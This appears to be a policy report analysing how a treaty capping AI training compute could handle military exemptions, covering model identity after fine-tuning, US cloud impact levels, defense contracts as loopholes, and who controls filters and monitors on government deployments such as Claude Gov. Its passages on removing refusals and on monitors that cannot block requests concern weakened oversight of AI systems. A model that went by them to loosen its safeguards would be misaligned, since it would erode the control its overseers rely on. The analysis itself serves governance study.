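| Change in capability | Probably same on broad scores, perhaps new on military tasks | Probably new | Same |
| Declared purpose | New if declared as military only | New if declared as military only | New if declared as military only |
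| Descent | Same | Same | Same |
| Commission's rule, developer does the training | Same | Same | Same |
| Commission's rule, someone else does the training | No new provider | New provider | No new provider |

The light version's extra training used 0.2 per cent as much compute as Model A's training. The threshold is a third of Model A's training compute, or about 1.7×10^26 operations, so the extra training would have to be roughly 170 times larger to reach it. The extra training is also below the stricter fallback figure of 3.3×10^24. Inaccurate records of Model A's compute would be unlikely to change the result. A 30 per cent error in that estimate would be 1.5×10^26 operations, 150 times the light version's extra training, but the extra training would still be far below a third of Model A's compute.

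The heavy version is much less realistic. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, the computing for its extra training would cost between about $240 million and $1.1 billion, and nobody has announced a classified run of that size. But it shows that the Commission's rule, oddly, depends on who does the training. A defense ministry that trained the heavy version itself would become the provider of a modified model, while the same training by Model A's developer would still result in Model A.

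This makes sense for the AI Act, because the Commission has to decide who must file the paperwork, and the developer already has to file it for Model A. But under the same approach, a treaty inspector who wants to know which models exist would get two different answers for identical weights.

The one-third threshold also allows very large modifications to a model of this size. An outside company could add 1.6×10^26 operations to Model A and stay below the threshold, although that is more than the treaty allows for an entire civilian run. A treaty that used this threshold would also need a fixed ceiling on added operations.

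If the government version differs only in its filters, its weights are identical to the civilian version's, so it could count as a separate model only under the declared-purpose test. Recital 97 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) distinguishes a model from added components such as a user interface, and Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat better prompts and access to tools as leaving the underlying model unchanged. An inspector comparing capabilities would have to switch the filters off first, or the two versions would seem to differ. Under a declared-purpose test, two identical files could count as different models, which seems a good reason not to use that test alone.

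### If the government version is separate

The best argument for counting government versions as separate models is that they behave differently, and many safety rules concern behaviour. Claude Gov, for instance, refuses fewer requests than the commercial Claude, so an inspector who had tested one version's refusals would know little about the other's.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* supports this reasoning. It lets developers skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must have no known differences, including in its safety mitigations, that would materially increase the risk. A version with fewer refusals could easily fail the second condition even if it were no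 more capable.

Separate status would also make a treaty easier for governments to sign, because inspectors could examine the base model in the developer's data center without examining the government version, which might contain secrets.

Counting the light version as a separate model would be of limited help to the developer, because Model A's own training run would still break the cap. If the treaty counted only the extra training, the light version would use one hundredth of the permitted compute and wouldn't need an exemption.

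The developer would benefit only if the exemption extended back to the base model, which careless drafting could allow. Under the Commission's counting method, a model's total includes the compute used to produce any weights it starts from, so the light version's total is 5.01×10^26 operations. If a treaty used this method and exempted "military models", the developer could argue that all of these operations were exempt, including the 5×10^26 that also produced the commercial product. To prevent this, the treaty would have to state that the base model still counts in full, even if every military version of it is exempt.

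The treaty would also need a rule for distillation. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a large military model under the exemption, then uses it as the teacher for a civilian student model trained with 5×10^25 operations. Since the Commission lets developers leave the teacher's training out of the count, the student would be a new model at half the cap, even though much of its skill would come from a run too large for civilian use.

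### If the government version is the same model

The strongest argument for treating both versions as one model is how much they share. About 99.8 per cent of the light version's training compute went into the base model. The cap is supposed to prevent anyone from creating weights with certain abilities, and the base model already has most of those abilities before the light version's additional training starts.

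The classification would matter if inspectors found that Model A breached the treaty and ordered the developer to delete it. If the light version counted as a separate, exempt model, the armed forces would keep a nearly equivalent copy, and theft or a leak of that copy could undo the deletion. If the two counted as the same model, the order would cover both.

Descent is also harder to manipulate than the other tests, because a developer can't easily change an existing model's origin. If any change to the weights were enough to make a model separate, a developer could create as many "separate" models as it liked with little effort.

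The drawback is that the treaty would then apply to a military system. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer has to keep a model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle, and for the most powerful models it also has to keep assessing the risks. If a treaty imposed similar duties on every version, inspectors could ask what classified data the developer had used and how the model had failed in operations, which few defense ministries would agree to answer.

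Even a treaty that only capped training compute could interfere with military work. Suppose Model B was trained with 9.95×10^25 operations, just under a limit of 10^26. Another 1×10^24 operations of training for the armed forces would bring the total to 1.005×10^26, which the treaty would forbid, although it would allow the same extra training on a base model trained with slightly less compute. A commander would find that hard to accept, and the state would probably press for an allowance for military post-training.

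Drafters can overlook this question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted towards it. Fine-tuning probably does count towards the compute threshold in the EU AI Act.

A treaty would also have to say how to count training compute when a developer makes several versions of one base model. Suppose the base takes 5×10^25 operations, and the developer then uses another 3×10^25 each on a civilian version and a military one. Each version has received 8×10^25 operations, which is below the cap, but the developer has used 1.1×10^26 in total. Counting only the training that went into each version, including the base, seems fairer, because no single set of weights has benefited from all of it. This would also prevent secret work on the military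 version from making the civilian one illegal. If the developer later merged the two versions, however, the training for both would count, since the merged weights would draw on both.

### Using both definitions

Negotiators can use more than one definition of a model in the treaty, as the *Code of Practice for GPAI* already does. In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced ones with few or no safeguards, when developers assess a model's overall risk, but it means a single version when they compare models.

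A treaty could do much the same. For the training cap, it could define a model by descent and count the compute along each branch. All three versions would then belong to Model A, and the cap would apply to the base. For duties that depend on behaviour, such as testing which requests a model refuses, it could set rules for each version separately, with or without an exemption for the military one. An exemption for the light version would then excuse the armed forces from some tests, but it would not legalise Model A's training run.

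Inspectors would still need to know that the military branch stayed within its limits. One possible approach comes from medical regulation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes, including retraining its software. Changes that follow the plan and pass tests agreed in advance need no new application. A developer could similarly register a planned government version before training the base model, and the armed forces could then do the extra training without new approval.

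Such a plan should probably limit the amount of training rather than guarantee how the finished version will behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no reliable way to bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt anyone will develop one soon.

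## Can the security level of a government cloud mark where the exemption begins?

An inspector can check where a model runs more easily than what its developer trained it for. A treaty could therefore count a model as military when it runs in a cloud that the government has accredited for classified work. This hosting test would exempt a copy of Model A on a Secret network but not an identical copy in an ordinary data center. The United States has graded clouds for defense data for more than ten years and has approved many commercial AI models in that time, so we can test the idea against a good record.

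### How the United States grades its clouds

Federal agencies have to buy cloud services through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. An accredited outside assessor checks a service against a standard list of security controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. Until May 2026, FedRAMP graded services as Low, Moderate or High. FedRAMP (2026) describes the certification classes that replaced these grades as a way for providers to add assurance as demand from agencies grows. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 2026 everything that matters from the April community meeting*, Low became class B, Moderate class C and High class D. Most of the approvals below date from before the change and use the old names.

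The Defense Department adds its own requirements. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves clouds, sets them out by impact level in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss could do. "Controlled" information is unclassified information that a law or government policy requires agencies to protect.

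| Impact level | Information it may hold | Who may share the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and other unclassified information that needs little protection | Anyone, including the general public |
| 4 | Controlled information, and data that directly supports military operations | Federal, state, local and tribal governments, companies that support them, and sometimes other companies |
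| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors that work on Secret networks |

DISA dropped levels 1 and 3 when it issued its first cloud guide, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

At level 2, a FedRAMP Moderate or High approval is enough. For the higher levels, some part of the Defense Department has to sponsor the service. An outside assessor then tests it against the extra requirements, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. The office that wants to use the service separately decides whether to accept the remaining risk to its own data.

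### What is "IL7"?

The department's May 2026 announcement about classified networks, issued under the name War Department, refers to "Impact Level 7 (IL7)" without defining it. DISA's guide has no such level. It stops at Secret and refers readers with more sensitive work to other policies and to the intelligence agencies' clouds. An older version had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016).

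Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which is probably the best description available. A treaty that exempted "impact level 6 and above" would depend on the term IL7, which the official guide doesn't contain.

Intelligence agencies approve their clouds under a separate rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 503. Microsoft lists a DISA level 6 authorization for its Secret cloud and a Directive 503 approval for its Top Secret cloud, whose buildings must meet another directive. One cloud may need approval from both the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval to host Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence agencies and, separately, Top Secret work for the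 Defense Department.

### What accreditation tests

DISA's requirements are meant to protect information. The provider has to keep the department's data under US jurisdiction, support encryption with keys the department controls, and put its staff through background investigations. It may not mine the data for its own purposes.

The rules on separating customers get stricter with each level. At level 4, software barriers between customers are enough. At level 5, the hardware has to be physically separate from hardware used by customers outside the federal government. A level 6 cloud is a closed environment on dedicated hardware, in a building approved for classified material, and users reach it over private connections.

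A cloud's security level does not depend on what a model is for, how its developer trained it or what it refuses to do. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which lists the services covered by one level 6 authorization, includes an AI search tool alongside backup and billing. The Defense Department does test how models behave, as it did with Claude, but those tests are separate from the grading of clouds.

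Even the rules written for AI services are about data and access. To get priority treatment from FedRAMP, an AI service needs features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and there usually must be demand for it from at least five major agencies. One criterion mentions training, but it protects the customer's data and doesn't restrict the training itself. If the provider trains a model on that data, what the model learns may not leave the customer's environment without permission.

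### Commercial models at every level

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses also use OpenAI's models, was approved for all U.S. government data classification levels in about five months: FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 in September 2024, Top Secret early in 2025, and level 6 in February 2025 (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). Microsoft promised Top Secret users "the same best-in-class AI capabilities available to commercial customers" and named GPT-4o as an example (*Unlocking new possibilities*, 2025). OpenAI could not see these users' prompts.

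Claude was available at level 6 before it was approved for the lower levels. In November 2024 it became available on Palantir's platform, in an environment that already had level 6 accreditation, according to a joint release from Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon. Six months later, on 23 May 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced that two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, could be used for FedRAMP High and level 4 and 5 work on Amazon's government cloud. The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates this approval to June 2025, when Anthropic announced it.

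The same AWS notice announced approval for two of Meta's Llama 3 models, including the small 8B version, whose weights anyone can download. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced more models at these levels in June, some also open-weight. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at a lower level, FedRAMP Moderate, for ChatGPT Enterprise, its standard product for businesses.

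A model's security level depends on the cloud that hosts it. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) said government customers could use Claude at levels 4 and 5 on Amazon's cloud, but only at level 2 on Google's. If a treaty's military exemption had begun at level 4, it would have covered Claude on Amazon's cloud but not on Google's.

A cloud can also be accredited long before a particular model is deployed on it. Palmer (2025) announced in May that Google's air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks, had received level 6 authorization. Google was still negotiating over running Gemini in classified settings the following year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*.

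### What speaks for the hosting test

A treaty body could draw this line using records and checks that already exist. DISA keeps a catalog of the cloud services it has authorized, and FedRAMP publishes a listing for each service with its status, class and certification date. Outside assessors have done much of the checking, and providers have to keep reporting afterwards.

It would also be hard for a company to cross the line by accident. A provider can't get level 6 authorization until its buildings have a security clearance, and it can't get the clearance without a government contract that calls for classified work. To move a model into a level 6 cloud, somebody also has to set aside hardware, get staff cleared and connect the system to a Secret network, so changing a usage policy isn't enough.

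DISA expects a level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, but the separation rules also bar the provider from selling access to it on the open market. A company therefore couldn't serve the public from the exempt copy. The word "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act has a similar effect.

The public record is thinnest for classified clouds, though. FedRAMP's catalog excludes private clouds that only the Defense Department uses, and inspectors might not be able to see what runs on them.

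### Secret work that isn't military, and military work that isn't secret

Governments classify information to keep it from others, whatever the reason. Level 6 clouds may serve any federal agency with a Secret network, so diplomats could use one as well as soldiers. Google's examples of Secret and Top Secret data, as repeated by MeriTalk, include personnel records and translation for humanitarian work. A hosting test would exempt a model that translates for an aid mission if the agency ran it on a classified network.

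The opposite error is probably more common, because armed forces do much of their work on unclassified systems. GenAI.mil, for example, runs at level 5, and even level 4 is meant for data that directly supports military operations. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* describes a chatbot on the unclassified network that staff may use "for operational purposes", and bases that permission on security controls and data protection.

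Lowering the threshold to level 4 would exempt this work, but also much that has nothing to do with defense. State, local and tribal governments can use level 4 clouds, so a town council could end up with an exempt model. AWS also offers its approved models to "other enterprises" with the same security requirements. A level 5 threshold would exclude town councils but still include civilian agencies that run unclassified national security systems.

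A model's presence in a government cloud is weak evidence of military use. Civilian agencies and private companies also use AWS's government cloud. AWS made Claude Opus 4.8 available there in the second half of June (AWS, 2026), more than three months after Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Some of the most clearly military uses may not involve a cloud at all. For example, a test based on cloud accreditation would miss a small model that an army runs aboard a drone.

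### The state holds the stamp

In the American scheme, the Defense Department sponsors a cloud service, approves it and then uses it. Its chief information officer can also waive the authorization requirement. This is reasonable for protecting the department's own data, since the department bears the loss from any mistakes. If a treaty used these authorizations to define its military exemption, the same officials would decide how far their country's exemption extends, and they would gain from making it broad.

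A government could, without falsifying anything, classify more of its work and move it to Secret networks, which would make the models it used there exempt. Other parties to the treaty would find this hard to challenge, because governments disagree in good faith about what needs to be secret.

The government can also change how it labels security levels. FedRAMP did so on 4 May 2026 for administrative reasons, and a treaty signed in April 2026 that exempted models at "FedRAMP High" would have needed interpreting within weeks. Negotiators could avoid this problem by describing the protections they want instead of naming a level.

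A treaty couldn't rely on American security grades, because the other parties don't use them. DISA calls impact levels "a DOD construct only" and warns against confusing them with FedRAMP's. The French forces' agreement with Mistral promises infrastructure that France controls, but that promise doesn't indicate how secret the data is. A treaty could ask each state to name the networks it reserves for information classified Secret or above, although states may draw that boundary in different places.

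### A condition for deployment

The hosting test would work better as one of two conditions. A treaty could exempt a copy of a model from deployment rules only if the copy runs on a declared classified network and the armed forces use it for a military purpose. The first condition would stop a government from claiming the exemption for a model in an ordinary commercial cloud, where the same copy might also serve the public. The second would exclude the aid mission's translator.

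Most of GenAI.mil would then remain under the civilian rules, which seems acceptable for travel forms and memos. The armed forces would have a better case for exempting operational work at levels 4 and 5 and models on equipment in the field, and negotiators might have to add narrow exceptions for both. But the exemption would apply to particular copies of a model, so one copy could gain or lose it without affecting others with the same weights.

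### Why it can't settle the status of training

Accreditation usually comes long after a model's training. Anthropic was already offering Claude 3 Haiku to intelligence agencies in June 2024, and the model received its level 4 and 5 approval 11 months later. An inspector at the start of the training run would have found no accredited host, so the hosting test, like an exemption for "military use", comes too late to determine whether a training cap applies. If a later approval exempted the run retroactively, a developer could breach the cap and then excuse the breach by finding a government host.

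A treaty could instead exempt models that were trained in an accredited cloud. This is technically possible, since Microsoft's Top Secret cloud already lets customers train and build their own models. But then a government could exempt a frontier training run by accrediting the data center. The developer would have to keep other customers off the hardware for some months, which it might accept to escape the cap.

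The building's accreditation would also show little about where the model goes next. If the developer had trained the model on public data, the weights would contain no military secrets, and the government could let the company take them out and sell the model to the public.

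## Could a defense contract shelter a training run from treaty limits?

Before a training run starts, the best evidence of whether it is military is who ordered it. If a treaty exempts runs ordered by defense customers, developers therefore have a reason to seek such orders.

Suppose the company behind Model A wants to train with 5×10^26 operations, five times the treaty's civilian cap. It signs a contract to supply the finished model to its country's armed forces, and the state declares the run military, so the cap no longer applies. After training, the company delivers a government version. If the contract doesn't restrict how the company uses the base model, it also builds a product for the public from the same weights.

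A defense contract can shelter a training run from treaty limits without anyone lying. The armed forces get a model they want for much less than the price of training it, and the company gets a base model that it could not otherwise have trained. This can happen if each state decides for itself which runs are military and a later civilian sale doesn't undo the exemption.

### When the customer signs

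A contract signed before training is the best sign that somebody ordered the run, but the date alone proves little. According to contract papers obtained by The Intercept, the four companies with July 2025 awards agreed to give the Defense Department access to their best language models. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, long enough for a leading developer to train several models. If such an agreement counted as an order, it would cover every run the company started in those two years, even if the contract specified none of them. Negotiators would need to require an order for a particular run that states the run's size and why an existing model is inadequate.

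A government that wanted to call the next training run military could cite the same papers, in which the department said it hoped to refine frontier models for its own needs. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that AI companies were "far more closely integrated into DOD AI development" than people had understood. But in CDAO's announcement, Doug Matty, who then led the office that made the awards, spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions," which is how a buyer would describe products that companies make anyway.

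A contract signed after training can't be the reason for the run. For example, defense users already had Claude Gov before Anthropic received its award. If a later contract could exempt a run, a developer could train first and look for a military buyer afterwards.

The case is harder when the defense customer signs partway through a training run. The company could start Model A as a civilian project, use 0.9×10^26 operations, and sign a defense contract just before it reached the cap. If the exemption covered everything after the signature, the counted total would stay below the cap no matter how long training continued. The simplest solution is to fix a run's status on its first day, so that a run that starts as civilian stays civilian.

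### An order to build

A state could also order a company to train a model. The United States has publicly come closest to this at a meeting on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The government did not dispute an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it.

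Hegseth wanted a finished model on different terms, a much smaller demand than a new training run. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday and chosen the supply-chain designation instead. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that the government would order a frontier training run, though it does show that senior officials were willing to consider compelling a company.

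The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the president's power to move a defense order ahead of a company's other orders, which the government uses regularly, from two broader powers that courts have hardly tested. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. As written, these broader powers might let a president reserve a data center for one training run.

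The president's power to make a company build something it doesn't already sell is doubtful. Some federal agencies think the president has this power, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have had to grant it clearly and didn't. The regulations also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that even retraining Claude to remove its refusals would look much more like a new product than changing the contract would. An order for an entirely new base model would presumably be even harder to defend.

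These doubts matter only if the company challenges the order. A developer that wanted to escape the cap would welcome it, so an American court might never consider whether it was lawful. Congress most recently extended the act only through September 2026, so any later order would depend on a renewal.

An order under the act wouldn't prove that a training run had a military purpose. During the coronavirus pandemic, both the Trump and Biden administrations used the act to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits, so its use of "national defense" covers much that has nothing to do with armed forces. If a treaty accepted any such order as proof of military purpose, a government could exempt a training run meant for medical research.

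A state-led AI project would have a much better claim to the exemption. If a government commissioned a base model for its armed forces, paid the whole cost and kept the only copies of the weights, the training run would be military under almost any definition. The July 2025 awards, by contrast, paid only for prototypes. But if the government let its contractor keep a copy to sell, a state-led project would raise the same problem as Model A.

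### What the money shows

One way to test a claim that a training run is "for" the military is to compare what the military pays with the company's total revenue. The 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million each, or $25 million a quarter if spread over two years. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's filing to sell shares to the public, that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, one award would bring in at most about 0.15 per cent of the company's quarterly revenue. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

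The comparison only gives a sense of scale, since the department had cut Anthropic off by then. It also makes the award look smaller relative to revenue than it was in 2025. In the quarter when Anthropic won the award, its revenue was $1.4 billion, and $25 million would have been nearly 2 per cent of that.

The award is quite large compared with the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which took about as many operations as Model A. Two methods give this same median figure. One multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of around $2 an hour, and the other adds depreciation on purchased chips to the cost of power. Both rely on vague public statements by xAI about how much computing it used. The estimate is also below the range that Denain and Wu's assumptions give for Model A, mainly because it implies that xAI's chips ran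 closer to full speed. If the estimate is right, the $200 million award would have paid for about 40 per cent of Grok 4's training run.

Costs have been rising, however. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times as much as in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The most expensive run in the chart still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, but the chart covers only some models. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

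Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer of that size doesn't need $25 million a quarter from the armed forces to train its next model, and would almost certainly train it without that money, so it would be hard to argue that the training run was for the military.

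A low price doesn't prove the opposite, though. A company may charge little because a defense customer brings prestige, or because a rival would otherwise take the work. Anthropic once offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, but that price didn't reflect how much the government meant to use it.

### Model A under four rules

Suppose Model A's run costs $2 billion and a defense ministry pays $100 million of it, or 5 per cent, under a contract signed before training. The company also plans to sell the model to civilians. Whether the run is legal depends on how the treaty words its purpose test.

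| Rule | Operations counted | Allowed under the 10^26 cap? | Defense share that would make it legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any military purpose exempts the run | None | Yes | Any amount |
| The main purpose must be military | 5×10^26 | No | More than 50%, if money is the measure |
| The only purpose must be military | 5×10^26 | No | 100%, with no civilian product |
| The exemption is in proportion to the defense share | 4.75×10^26 | No | At least 80% |

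If the treaty exempted training runs with **any military purpose**, an inspector would need only a copy of the defense contract, dated before the run. But a developer could qualify with a one-dollar contract. Most leading American developers already have defense customers, so the cap would limit few training runs.

A **main-purpose rule** excludes Model A from the exemption as long as everyone agrees on what to measure. The phrase "principal purpose" in Google's old weapons pledge allowed general-purpose models, but similar wording in an exemption would exclude most of them.

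The weakness is that the accounting can be manipulated. A ministry could pay $1.1 billion for the run, and the company could return most of the money by discounting its services for years. Or the company could report a smaller total. If it already owned the chips, it might argue that electricity was the run's only cost. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at the prices it assumes. Model A's electricity bill would be similar, and the ministry's $100 million would more than cover it.

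An inspector might also want to count the research behind the run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. At those rates, a developer that spent $2 billion on final runs would have spent about $9 billion to $21 billion on research computing in total, and the ministry's share would fall to around 1 per cent or less. The same contract could therefore pay for less than a hundredth of the project or for all of it, depending on which costs the accountants include.

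Negotiators could reduce disputes by agreeing on the method in advance, such as by pricing every chip-hour at a standard rate. Inspectors would still need audited accounts and every contract between the company and the state, including those signed after the run. The papers in which the company's managers approved the run would be especially useful, since managers who commit $2 billion have presumably seen a forecast of who will pay it back.

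Model A fails the exclusive-purpose test because the company plans to sell it to the public. A token defense contract would not be enough for it to pass, because the armed forces would have to pay the full $2 billion. That is more than the US Defense Department plans to spend on the Maven Smart System through 2029.

A company could still get around the rule by waiting. It could promise to sell Model A only to the armed forces and announce a year later that its plans had changed. It could also set up a defense subsidiary to train the model and later license the weights to the parent company. Records from the time of the run wouldn't show either plan, so inspectors would need to know who held copies, and on what terms, for as long as the weights existed.

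The last rule exempts compute in proportion to the ministry's share of the cost. The ministry pays for 5 per cent of Model A, which exempts 2.5×10^25 operations. The other 4.75×10^26 still count, far above the cap of 10^26. If the defense share is s, the largest permitted run is 10^26 / (1 − s). A 5 per cent share raises the limit to about 1.05×10^26, and a 50 per cent share doubles it. Model A would be legal if the ministry paid at least 80 per cent of the cost, or $1.6 billion.

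The civilian product benefits from all 5×10^26 operations, whoever paid for them. The rule would also give developers a reason to sell defense customers just enough of a run to get under the cap. A company planning a run of 1.04×10^26 operations could do this with a defense contract for 4 per cent of it. Inspectors would need the same records as for the main-purpose rule, but the records would have to be more precise, because a single percentage point could decide whether a run was legal.

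The exclusive test seems the best of the four because only it requires an army to pay the full cost of a model to get the exemption, and that payment is much harder to fake than a statement of purpose.

### Data centers on military land

A state could also argue that a training run is military because of where it takes place. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to speed up data center construction. It told the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to identify suitable federal sites, according to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*. The armed forces have since offered land on several bases to private developers.

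A data center's location on a military base is weak evidence that its work is military. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that private companies will own, finance and run the centers on its land, and that the centers "will primarily support commercial use". The Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use of them. In return for the land, it gets cash or payment in kind, which may go towards base gyms and chapels, and priority access to some of the power during a blackout. If the government claimed that a training run there was military, it would have to explain why it had described the centers as primarily commercial.

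The Army's plans are more ambiguous. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a data center at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-center operator CyrusOne to build one at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Each project should attract billions of dollars in private investment under a 50-year lease, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes the centers as commercial but quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll calling them "a critical resource" for the Army's use of AI.

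Task & Purpose reports that the Army would receive access to computing power in exchange for the land, and Truthout reports that the developers could sell any leftover capacity on the open market. The leases were not yet final in March, and the Army expected the first center to start operating in fiscal year 2027.

This kind of exchange would complicate any test based on money. If the Army let a company train Model A on the Army's share of the chips, it would be compensating the company with computing, and the contract might show no payment. The two sides could value that computing at whatever price gave them the funding share they wanted. A standard price per chip-hour would help with this too.

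Military land also gives a state an excuse to keep inspectors out. The Air Force says it will try to move the base fence so that data-center staff don't have to pass through military security. Where it can't, staff will have to meet the base's entry requirements, and foreign inspectors are unlikely to get easier treatment. A government could therefore hide a civilian training run more easily on some bases, even if the run didn't qualify for the exemption.

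### Would it be worth the trouble?

A developer may gain very little from sheltering a run this way. Suppose the treaty counted an exempt model in full from the day its developer released it to civilians. The company would own a $2 billion model that it could sell only to armed forces. At $100 million a year, the most that one of the 2025 awards could have paid, it would take 20 years to recover the cost of the run, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Almost all the money is in the civilian market, so a company shut out of it would do better to train a smaller model within the cap.

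This is a strong argument against the simplest version of the scheme, but it holds only if the state enforces the rule on release. Stopping a sale at that stage would be harder than refusing permission to train. The same state would have declared the run military, and by then its armed forces might depend on the company. The developer, with a finished model and a large training bill, would also press the state to allow the sale.

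The company could also profit from Model A without releasing it. Its engineers could use the model to write code or run experiments for the next civilian product, or distil it into a smaller model that stayed under the cap. If the treaty counted only public release, none of these uses would subject Model A to the cap. The company might also keep the weights and wait for governments to raise the cap.

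For a developer that expects its rivals to obey the treaty, a year's private use of a model five times larger than theirs could easily be worth $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than eight times that. A rule on civilian release would therefore discourage sheltering only if it also covered developers' internal use of exempt models.

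## Do safety obligations follow a model into military use?

A treaty that capped training would probably also require developers to test their models, report serious accidents and protect the weights from theft. Suppose the company behind Model A, the imaginary model above the treaty's cap, has these duties for its public product and then delivers a government version to a classified network. The company can still carry out some of these duties from outside the network, but others depend on whoever runs the servers, and limits on use depend on the people using the model.

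| Duty | Who has it | What happens when the armed forces host the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Developer | Survives, because the developer can test before delivery |
| Protect the weights | Developer | The developer guards its own copies and the armed forces guard theirs |
| Report serious incidents | Developer | Survives on paper, but the developer may never hear of an incident |
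| Filter and monitor requests | Whoever runs the deployment | Passes to the armed forces unless the developer runs the service |
| Keep to the permitted uses | User | Depends on a contract or law that binds the armed forces |

The user's duties are the hardest for a developer to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before they approve an AI weapon's action, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The developer's filters might detect the request that produced a list of targets, but not how long an officer spent reading the list.

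### Who controls the safeguards?

Anthropic relied on its contract. Claude Gov's monitor could not block a request, and the company could not see what the Defense Department asked. In a declaration cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department be required to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of Anthropic's two red lines. Michael treated this as a demand for a role in military decisions. The procedure would have been a weak safeguard, since Anthropic would have learned of a prohibited use only if the department chose to call.

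*A Tale of Three Contracts*, which the blogger thezvi wrote days after the February dispute, describes classifiers on Claude Gov that could refuse requests outright and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. The court's later findings contradict both points. The findings are more reliable because they rest on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut.

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters, runs the models only in the cloud and keeps cleared staff involved. If so, the developer keeps the duty to filter and monitor. But the contract wording OpenAI published does not mention this discretion. It allows use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI may be relying on the second phrase to justify filters that block a lawful request. The discretion could also be set out in the contract's "System Oversight"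 section, which the government blacked out.

A filter that refuses a lawful request might breach the contract. According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic and the department fought so hard over the "all lawful use" clause partly because of a belief that it would make designing such refusals illegal. Thezvi does not vouch for this legal theory.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, though it does not expect to need to. Doing so would be awkward during a war. The department blacklisted Anthropic partly because it feared a supplier might withdraw its model during an operation.

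The limits on surveillance also depend on how they are worded. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the department had agreed on stronger language but had not formally signed it. OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement reflects its red lines. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom thezvi quotes, thought the new language was an improvement, but that a determined government lawyer might get around it by arguing that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time, so a single search of purchased location data would be neither.

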